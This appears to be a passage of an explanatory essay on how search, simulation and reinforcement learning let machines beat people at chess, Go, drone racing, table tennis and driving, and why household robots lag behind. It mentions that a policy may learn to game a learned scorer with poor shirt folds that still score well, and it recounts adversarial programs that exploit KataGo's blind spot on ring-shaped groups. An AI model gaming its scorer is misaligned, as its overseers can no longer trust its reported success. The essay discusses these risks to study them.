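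*Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025) reports that AlphaZero started from random play and the rules of chess, and overtook Stockfish, then the best chess program, after about 20 million games and nine hours of training. The AlphaZero preprint, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), reports that AlphaZero examined 80,000 chess positions a second and Stockfish 70 million. AlphaZero made up for examining nearly 900 times fewer positions by searching more selectively.

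Suppose each of the 20 million games contained 100 positions and no position occurred twice. The games would then cover one part in 5 × 10^33 of Shannon's dictionary. If the search examined another thousand positions for each of these, the share would still be about one part in 5 × 10^30.

The size of the space was also a poor guide to whether the method would work. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on learning in games, puts the number of positions at 10^47 for chess and 10^71 for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Shogi is 10^24 times larger by this count, yet AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go with the same design.

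These successes came under conditions that favour search. The program receives the exact position instead of a camera image, the rules determine the position after each move, and every game ends with an undisputed result.

### A chess network that plays without search

A program can also do its searching in advance. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a network to play chess without looking ahead during the game. They took 10 million games that people had played on the website Lichess, extracted about 530 million different positions, and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. A single copy of Stockfish would have needed about 24 years to produce the resulting 15.3 billion estimates.

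The largest network has 270 million parameters. It receives a position and a legal move, and predicts Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning after that move. To play, a program runs the network once for every legal move and picks the move with the highest prediction.

The network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess. Its training positions make up about one part in 2 × 10^34 of Shannon's dictionary. Some of the positions it encounters were still in its training data, because games often begin the same way, and 14.7% of the positions in the ordinary test set also appeared in training. This overlap can't explain its results on a separate set of 10,000 chess puzzles. The network found the complete solution to 95.4% of them, although only 1.33% of their starting positions were in the training data.

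Ruoss and colleagues conclude that the network learned to approximate Stockfish's method instead of memorising answers. The approximation has clear gaps. Against other programs on Lichess, the network rated 2299. Its rating against humans was higher, but humans may resign lost games that programs play on, programs may punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely, and the two groups' ratings may not be comparable. In a tournament among programs, the network also rated 2299, while Stockfish, at the setting that produced the labels, rated 2711. At that difference, the network's expected score against Stockfish is about 9%.

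The play also involved some search. The network sometimes played aimlessly when it was winning easily, because many moves had nearly the same predicted value. So when its top five moves all had a predicted winning chance above 99%, Ruoss and colleagues checked this with Stockfish and, if Stockfish's evaluation confirmed it, used Stockfish to choose among the five.

Search during play still makes these programs much stronger. In the same tournament, AlphaZero rated 2470 with 400 search trials per move and 1992 when it only compared the network's estimates for the positions one move ahead. For Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's method, the corresponding ratings were 2858 and 2418.

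The experiment resembles behaviour cloning, except that Stockfish rated every legal move in each position, about 29 on average, while a robot demonstration shows only one action for each observation. Smaller networks trained on all the ratings solved 83.3% of puzzles, while those trained on the best move alone solved 65.7%. Further tests suggested that much of the difference came from the larger number of labels.

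Later networks were stronger. Daniel Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero team, in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), adapted the network's design to chess. According to Ruoss and colleagues, these networks outperform those of similar size from the Lichess experiment and need less computation. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) studies BT4, a Leela network that plays at grandmaster level using only its move probabilities. BT4 won all five games against a human player rated above 2100, a small test against someone well below grandmaster level. Its training games came from self-play with tree search, so its skill also comes from earlier search. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) again uses labels from Stockfish to train a network, then tests it on positions unlike those in its training data.

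For robots, the difficulty is that nobody has an equivalent of Stockfish that can rate every possible action in a kitchen.

### Positions that ordinary play never reached

Go has about 10^172 possible positions, and KataGo plays it far better than any person. Wang and colleagues trained a second program to beat KataGo, to find positions that KataGo handles badly.

KataGo's network stayed fixed while the second program, the adversary, played against it many times. The adversary learned only from its own moves. During its tree search, it could query KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the network's parameters. It first played early, weak versions of KataGo that did no search, then stronger ones as it started to win.

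The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing at such moments, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 test games. But a new adversary trained against the corrected program found a different weakness.

In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying all the empty points next to it. The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group and then surrounds it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring.

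This adversary beat KataGo in 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. With ten million visits per move, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. That much search can take over an hour per move on a good home computer. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

The adversary plays Go so poorly that amateurs beat it. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, studied its games and learned to use the trick without a computer. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He even won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start. A professional given that advantage would almost never lose.

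KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals had used it, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had previously exploited these weaknesses. Ordinary games almost never lead to such rings, so KataGo's probability-weighted coverage was excellent for its usual opponents. The adversary changed which positions were probable, much as an attacker can choose a list that slows down quicksort.

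The result weakens step 3 of the reply. People haven't seen most Go positions either, but they understand these rings, so a machine can have gaps where people don't. A high win rate shows only that KataGo is better in the positions its usual opponents produce.

### How far have defences worked?

KataGo's developer responded by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the trick was under way, and later raised this to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary stopped winning. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues then trained new adversaries against this defence and two others.

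The second defence was nine rounds of training an adversary and then training KataGo to beat it. The third was a new Go program built around a vision transformer, to test whether KataGo's convolutional network had caused the weakness.

| Defence | New adversary's method | Defender's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | Gets KataGo to give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
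| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, adversary from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, adversary trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. The adversary in the fifth row won only 4% of its games when KataGo used 4,096 visits. The one in the second row won 27% at 65,536 visits, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI. Stopping a known attack also took few resources. But KataGo learned to handle the rings it had trained on, not rings in general, although people hardly notice the differences between one ring and another.

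The results for the vision transformer suggest that the convolutional network wasn't the cause. Tseng and colleagues think self-play may be the cause. A program that plays only against itself has an opponent with the same blind spots, so neither side learns to attack or defend the ring. They haven't tested this directly, and they suggest training against a wider range of opponents.

People don't choose kitchen cups to make a robot fail, so a robot could have similar gaps and rarely encounter them. The risk is greater where people may try to trick the robot or where conditions change. For example, π0 failed every time when the table was slightly lower, even though nobody had searched for a height that would make it fail.

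### What search needs

AlphaZero searches in two ways. During training, it searches over policies through self-play, adjusting its network based on how the games end. At run time, it searches over actions with a tree search at each turn. Both searches need a way to find out what an action leads to, a score for the result, and enough trials or time, but robots meet these requirements differently for each search.

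A search over actions has to predict their results before the robot moves. In chess, a program can compute these results exactly from the rules, for any number of moves. A robot has to predict how a cup will slide or a cloth will fold, and its prediction errors add up over many steps, much as a policy's mistakes do. The robot can limit this accumulated error by looking only a few steps ahead and planning again after each new observation.

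A robot policy also has little time to search. If it issues 50 actions a second, it has 0.02 seconds for each. Even at AlphaZero's speed, it could examine only 1,600 positions in that time, and simulating contact between objects can take much longer than applying a rule of chess. Planning a chunk of actions at once gives the search more time, but the robot then reacts more slowly to surprises.

A search over policies can run before the robot starts work, using real or simulated trials instead of predictions at run time. Ren and colleagues improved their mug-lifting policy this way in simulation. The finished policy acts quickly, but it has been tested only in the kinds of situation that came up during the search. If the simulated friction is wrong, the search will favour policies that exploit the error.

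Real trials avoid that problem but take longer. AlphaZero needed 20 million games to overtake Stockfish. At one minute per trial, the same number of trials would take one robot 38 years of continuous work, or a thousand robots two weeks. Someone would also have to reset the objects and replace broken ones. A robot that starts from demonstrations may need far fewer trials than a program that starts from random play.

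The score can fail in either kind of search. A chess game has a clear result, but a person or another program has to judge whether a kitchen is tidy. If a robot's score only records whether the gripper has closed around something, a policy that picks up the wrong object gets the full score. Searching longer doesn't necessarily correct a bad score. KataGo examined millions of continuations per move and still lost most games to the ring, because its network kept rating the ring as safe.

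A robot that searches over actions also needs an accurate estimate of where objects are. A chess program is given the position of every piece, but a robot has to infer the positions of objects from its cameras. If it mistakes a glass cup for empty table, even a perfect search can plan a path through the cup. Search can reduce how many actions people have to demonstrate, but the robot still has to learn to interpret images.

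## Where have robots beaten people, and how did they do it?

Robots have beaten champion pilots at drone racing and ranked professionals at table tennis. Waymo's driverless taxis have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on comparable roads. In racing and table tennis, separate software reduces the camera images to a short list of numbers, such as the position and spin of a ball. The winning policies receive those numbers instead of the images, and learn how to act on them by practising in a simulator. Household robots have no simulator that good, and they are compared with people, who seldom fail at household tasks.

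### Racing drones

Human drone racers steer by watching video from the drone's camera through goggles. In 2022, Swift became the first autonomous drone to beat champion-level pilots in head-to-head races. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Elia Kaufmann and colleagues, 2023) reports that Swift won 15 of 25 races against three champions and flew the fastest time.

Swift's policy receives an estimate of the drone's state, including its position, speed and orientation. The estimate comes from a stereo camera, motion sensors and a network that detects the gates. The researchers also used a motion-tracking system to learn what errors the estimate tended to contain, so Swift depended on equipment that most places don't have.

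*MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone that works without such equipment. It has one ordinary camera and a motion sensor, and turns images into motor commands as follows.

1. A network marks which pixels of a 384-by-384 image belong to a gate.
2. A second program finds the corners of the gate.
3. Because the size and approximate location of every gate are known, the corners reveal where the drone is.
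4. A filter combines this position with the motion sensor's readings.
5. A small policy network, with three layers of 64 neurons, turns the estimated state into motor commands 500 times a second.

A colour image of that size has 442,368 values, but by the fifth step only the estimated state is left. This compression also made the drone robust to corrupted images. It once completed both laps with half of its images corrupted by electrical interference, because the program discards corners that don't fit the expected position. The program depends on the gates being rectangular, whereas a human pilot adapts to other shapes without training.

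In April 2025 MonoRace won a knockout tournament in Abu Dhabi against three human world champions. The drone finished the first two rounds in 17.18 and 16.59 seconds, and its opponents didn't finish. In the final, neither drone recorded a finishing time. The fastest human time in any heat was 19.14 seconds, so the machine was clearly faster, but three races are too few to show how often it crashes. The network that flew the first round completed five of its seven flights. The most reliable network, which was slower, completed 38 of 43.

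In a longer contest in January 2026, MinChan Kim, a human world champion, narrowly beat an autonomous drone from the team TII Racing in a best-of-nine final, according to ITWeb's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026). Khaleej Times reported in Arabic that the score was 4–4 before the last race, in which the drone hit a gate and couldn't recover. A researcher from TII Racing said that a human pilot can recover after a collision but their drone can't, and that lighting absent from the training data can disturb its camera.

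Researchers have also trained policies that fly drones directly from images, but Bahnam and colleagues write that these have not yet matched the best systems that estimate the drone's state first. Drone racing is therefore good evidence that a machine using a camera can beat people, but weaker evidence that one network can learn the whole mapping from pixels to actions at that level.

### Practice in simulation

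Both drones learned to fly by reinforcement learning, in which a policy tries actions and training makes the actions that lead to more reward more likely. This search over policies needs more trials than a real drone could survive. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, Swift's training took 100 million simulated steps, which a desktop computer completed in 50 minutes. A real drone taking 100 steps a second would have to fly nonstop for more than 11 days, and it would crash constantly early in training.

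The usual way to stop a policy from exploiting the simulator's errors is domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's settings at random during training. For MonoRace, these settings include how strongly the air slows the drone and how fast a motor responds. Bahnam and colleagues let most of them vary by 40% or 50% either side of their measured values. If a policy flies well across the whole range, the measured values only need to be close enough that the real drone falls inside it. In the fastest lap, the drone flew stably even though the measured forces sometimes went outside a 30% range.

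The same idea works for appearance. The gate-finding network learned mostly from artificial images, about seven for each real one. A program scaled, rotated and warped pictures of gates, pasted them onto backgrounds such as warehouses and car parks, and varied the colours and noise. Because the program placed each gate, it could label the artificial images automatically.

Randomisation protects only against errors that someone thought to vary. The simulator predicted MonoRace's lap times well but its crash rates poorly, because it didn't reproduce the vision system's in-flight mistakes. Varying more settings can also make a policy overcautious, since it has to fly even the worst drone in the range safely.

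### Table tennis

In 2024 a robot from Google DeepMind played 29 table tennis matches against people and won 13. *Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis* (2024) reports that it beat all the beginners, won 55% of its matches against intermediate players, and lost every match against the most advanced players.

Sony AI's robot Ace has since reached a much higher level. Nine cameras locate the ball 200 times a second, and three sensors that register only changes in brightness measure its spin. The policy works from these estimates. Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* (2026) puts the delay from sensing to movement at 20.2 milliseconds, compared with about 230 for elite players. Part of Ace's advantage therefore comes from its sensors, which stand around the court and have no human equivalent.

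Ace learned its strokes entirely in simulation. According to Sony AI's *Ace Research Project*, the simulated rallies start from situations in recorded human games, so the practice concentrates on shots that people play. A second network, needed only during training, evaluates the policy's actions. It receives perfect information about the ball, while the policy receives only what its sensors could measure.

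The robot's design reduces how much it has to learn. In *Hardware Design for Table Tennis Robot Capable of Beating Professional Players*, Mukai, Adodin and colleagues (2026) explain that the arm is symmetrical, so every practice stroke on the left can be mirrored and used as one on the right. They aimed to model the racket's position to within 0.4 centimetres, a tenth of the ball's diameter, because the simulator is useful only if the real arm moves as predicted.

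In April 2025 Ace won three of five matches against elite players, whom Walia (2026), in *Table tennis robot defeats some of world's best players*, describes as having over ten years' experience and training about 20 hours a week. It lost both matches against professionals. A year later it was beating professionals too. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) lists its results from February to April 2026:

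| Opponent | Best world ranking | Share of matches Ace won | External umpires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hirano (woman) | 5 | 100% | yes |
| Kihara (woman) | 13 | 100% | yes |
| Shiomi (woman), two sessions | 32 | 75% and 100% | no |
| Ryuzaki (man) | 99 | 33% | yes |
| Okano (man) | 179 | 100% | no |
| Nagao (woman) | 195 | 100% | no |
| Igarashi (man) | 211 | 50% | yes |
| Ono (man) | 296 | 0% | no |

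Ace won at least one match against seven of these eight players. Mukai and colleagues count eight of nine, perhaps because they treat Shiomi's two sessions separately. The matches followed official rules with a few exceptions, such as a one-handed serve and no changing of sides. Ace's results against the men are mixed. Hirano guessed that it would rank in the top ten among women but only around 50th among men, because a stronger serve or more power could break through its defence.

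None of the eight players had faced Ace before. A professional who could study it for months might find a weakness, as the adversary did with KataGo's handling of rings in Go. A member of the Ace team says that new opponents reveal previously unseen flaws, and the team uses such matches to improve the simulator. The engineers didn't discover that their model overestimated air resistance on very fast balls until stronger players forced the robot into harder smashes. Those smashes flew too far, although they had landed on the table in simulation.

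A program searches for Ace's serves by generating serve motions, predicting which will be competitive, and testing the most promising and unusual ones in simulation. At first, the simulated ball always left the robot's cup in the same way, and many of the serves failed on the real robot. Far fewer failed when the simulated toss varied.

Ace has also coped with situations that its simulator doesn't model well. AIhub's *Sony AI table tennis robot outplays elite human players* (2026) describes how it changed its swing in time to return balls that had clipped the net. The policy recomputes its movement up to 1,000 times a second from the latest estimate of the ball, so it doesn't need training on net contact if the ball's new path resembles one from its training.

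### Driverless cars

Waymo's taxis combine cameras, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and radar with detailed maps of their service areas. The company develops the driving software using recorded driving and simulation. Researchers compare the cars' crashes per mile with those of human drivers in the same places.

The main peer-reviewed study, by Kristofer Kusano and colleagues (2025), covers 56.7 million driverless miles. Vehicle-to-vehicle crashes at intersections fell the most, with the rate of those causing a reported injury 96% below the human benchmark (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that injury crashes involving a single vehicle also fell significantly. An earlier comparison by Kusano and colleagues, over 7.1 million miles, found 80% fewer crashes with any reported injury and 55% fewer crashes reported to the police.

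Insurance claims give similar results and don't depend on police reports. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury than the general driving population, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Compared with newer cars that have modern driver-assistance systems, the reductions were 86% and 90%. The 92% figure is based on only two injury claims, compared with about 26 expected from human drivers. With so few claims, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 72% to 99%.

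All of these numbers have limitations. Waymo employees wrote the Kusano studies, and the company supplies the mileage data. People don't report many minor crashes, so researchers have to estimate the true human crash rate, and too large a correction would make Waymo's cars look safer by comparison than they are. The human average also includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a car that is safer than average may not be safer than a careful driver. Waymo also decides where its cars operate, and its staff can remotely advise a car when its software is uncertain what to do.

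Mohamed Abdel-Aty and Shengxuan Ding (2024) used a different method, matching crashes of automated and human-driven cars by circumstances, and got less favourable results. Automated cars were less likely to crash in most situations, but about five times as likely at dawn or dusk and twice as likely when turning. The study's data included cars with a safety driver on board. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* uses only data from driverless operation. It compares the mix of crash types instead of crash rates, so it needs no mileage figures from the companies. Its results agree with the reductions Kusano and colleagues found in intersection and single-vehicle crashes.

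The evidence on injuries is strong in the cities studied, but fatal crashes are still too rare for a firm comparison. The US has about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so a fleet would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate is lower. Waymo passed 200 million miles in February 2026.

### Why housework is a harder contest

A table tennis point ends when a player fails to return the ball, so a robot can win by missing less often than its opponent. The robot Ace beat elite players while returning somewhat over 75% of balls at the higher spin rates. Housework has no opponent whose mistakes can offset the robot's. A person who puts away 30 dishes a day and breaks one a year fails about once in 11,000 attempts. A robot that succeeded 75% of the time would drop seven or eight dishes a day.

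The success rates reported so far are well short of that. The policies that Lin, Hu and colleagues trained in 32 rooms succeeded in 85% to 93% of attempts in new rooms, and Xiaomi's robot reached 98% at one factory task, inserting nuts. A robot that handles 30 dishes a day would fail about 1,100 times a year at a 90% success rate and about 220 times at 98%.

Few developers time a person at the same task. Dyna Robotics did, and reported in April 2025 that its policy DYNA-1 had folded napkins for 24 hours with a 99.4% success rate, at about 60% of human speed. These are the company's own figures for one repetitive task. A slow robot can still be useful because it can work at night, but failing about once every 170 napkins matters more if each failure stops the robot until someone comes to help.

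Simulation also helps less here. A table tennis ball is rigid and light and touches the racket only for an instant, yet Sony's engineers needed years of match data to model its flight and bounce. A kitchen robot stays in contact with what it handles, and a small error in simulated friction can make the robot drop a wet plate. Cloth, food and tangled cables are even harder to simulate. Randomising friction prepares a policy for slippery and rough plates, but not for a bag that tears if the simulator doesn't model tearing.

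Scoring is less reliable too. A program can easily detect that a drone has passed through a gate, but if another network scores how neatly a robot folds shirts, the policy may learn to make poor folds that the network scores highly.

### Learning on real robots

A policy can also practise on the real robot instead of in a simulator. Jianlan Luo and colleagues did this in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (preprint 2024, *Science Robotics* 2025), on tasks that included inserting a memory module into a computer's motherboard. Their policy does receive camera images, along with the arm's own state. A person gives a few demonstrations and takes over when the robot gets stuck, and a separately trained network uses the images to classify each attempt as a success or failure.

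The policies reached nearly perfect success after one to two and a half hours of practice. On average, they succeeded twice as often as policies trained by imitation on a similar amount of human data, and worked 1.8 times as fast. But each policy learned one task at one workstation, so probably few of the situations it would meet in other workplaces are close to ones it trained on.

Physical Intelligence applied the idea to a vision-language-action model in *π\*0.6* (2025). The model learns from demonstrations, its own attempts and people's corrections. People mark whether each attempt succeeded, and a second network learns from these marks to estimate how close the robot is to finishing. The policy learns to prefer actions that improve this estimate. On some of the hardest tasks, such as making espresso and folding varied laundry, successes per hour more than doubled and the failure rate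 fell by about half.

Halving failures is a large gain for one round of practice, but a robot that starts at 90% success needs about ten halvings to reach one failure in 10,000 attempts.

### Planning with learned world models

A robot could instead learn its own simulator, here called a world model, which is a network that predicts what will happen after a given action. *A Step Toward World Models* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) finds that researchers still disagree about the definition. Some models predict whole video frames, while others predict only a compressed description of the scene. Robots use these models to choose actions and to produce artificial practice for a policy.

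Finn, Ebert and colleagues (2018) gave an early demonstration in *Visual model-based reinforcement learning as a path towards generalist robots*. Two arms moved at random among toys, cups and cloth for two weeks, while a network learned to predict the next camera images from the current one and the arm's commands. A user then clicked on an object and its destination. The robot sampled many sequences of actions, predicted the result of each, kept the best and sampled again near them. It carried out the first action, took a new image and repeated the process. It could fold shorts and put an apple on a plate, although its predictions were far from perfect.

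This method searches over actions starting from pixels, and it needs no demonstrations of the task. The random movements provided data on the consequences of actions, but no examples of correct actions. That data still helped the robot act on objects it had never encountered. This contradicts premise 4 of the counting argument, though in a different way from behaviour cloning.

Meta's *V-JEPA 2* (2025) is a much larger system of this kind. It learned from over a million hours of internet video, then from about 62 hours of robot recordings. In laboratories that weren't in those recordings, it picked up unfamiliar objects and put them elsewhere in 65% to 80% of attempts. The researchers supplied pictures of the goal and the intermediate steps, so the robot didn't have to plan the whole task at once. It also took about 16 seconds to search for each action, which is too slow to catch a slipping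 cup, while π0 issues 50 actions a second.

### Which requirements does each domain meet?

Drone racing and table tennis come closest to the conditions that search had in chess: predictable results, a clear score, plentiful trials and a good estimate of the situation. Driverless taxis have a good estimate of the situation and a lot of real experience, but the crashes that matter most are too rare to learn from directly. Factory work can meet most of these conditions if engineers keep the task narrow, while general housework meets none of them well.

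| Domain | Predicting results | Scoring them | Supply of trials | Estimating the situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone racing | good simulator, except for vision errors | gates passed and time | plentiful in simulation | one camera and known gates |
| Table tennis | simulator corrected with match data | where the ball lands | plentiful in simulation | 12 sensors around the court |
| Driverless taxis | hard where other people react | crashes are clear but rare | over 200 million real miles | cameras, lidar, radar and maps |
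| One factory task | contact is hard to simulate | a sensor or trained judge | hours of real practice | fixed cameras, known parts |
| General housework | learned models, short and slow | people or a fallible judge | slow, with objects to reset | unfamiliar rooms and objects |
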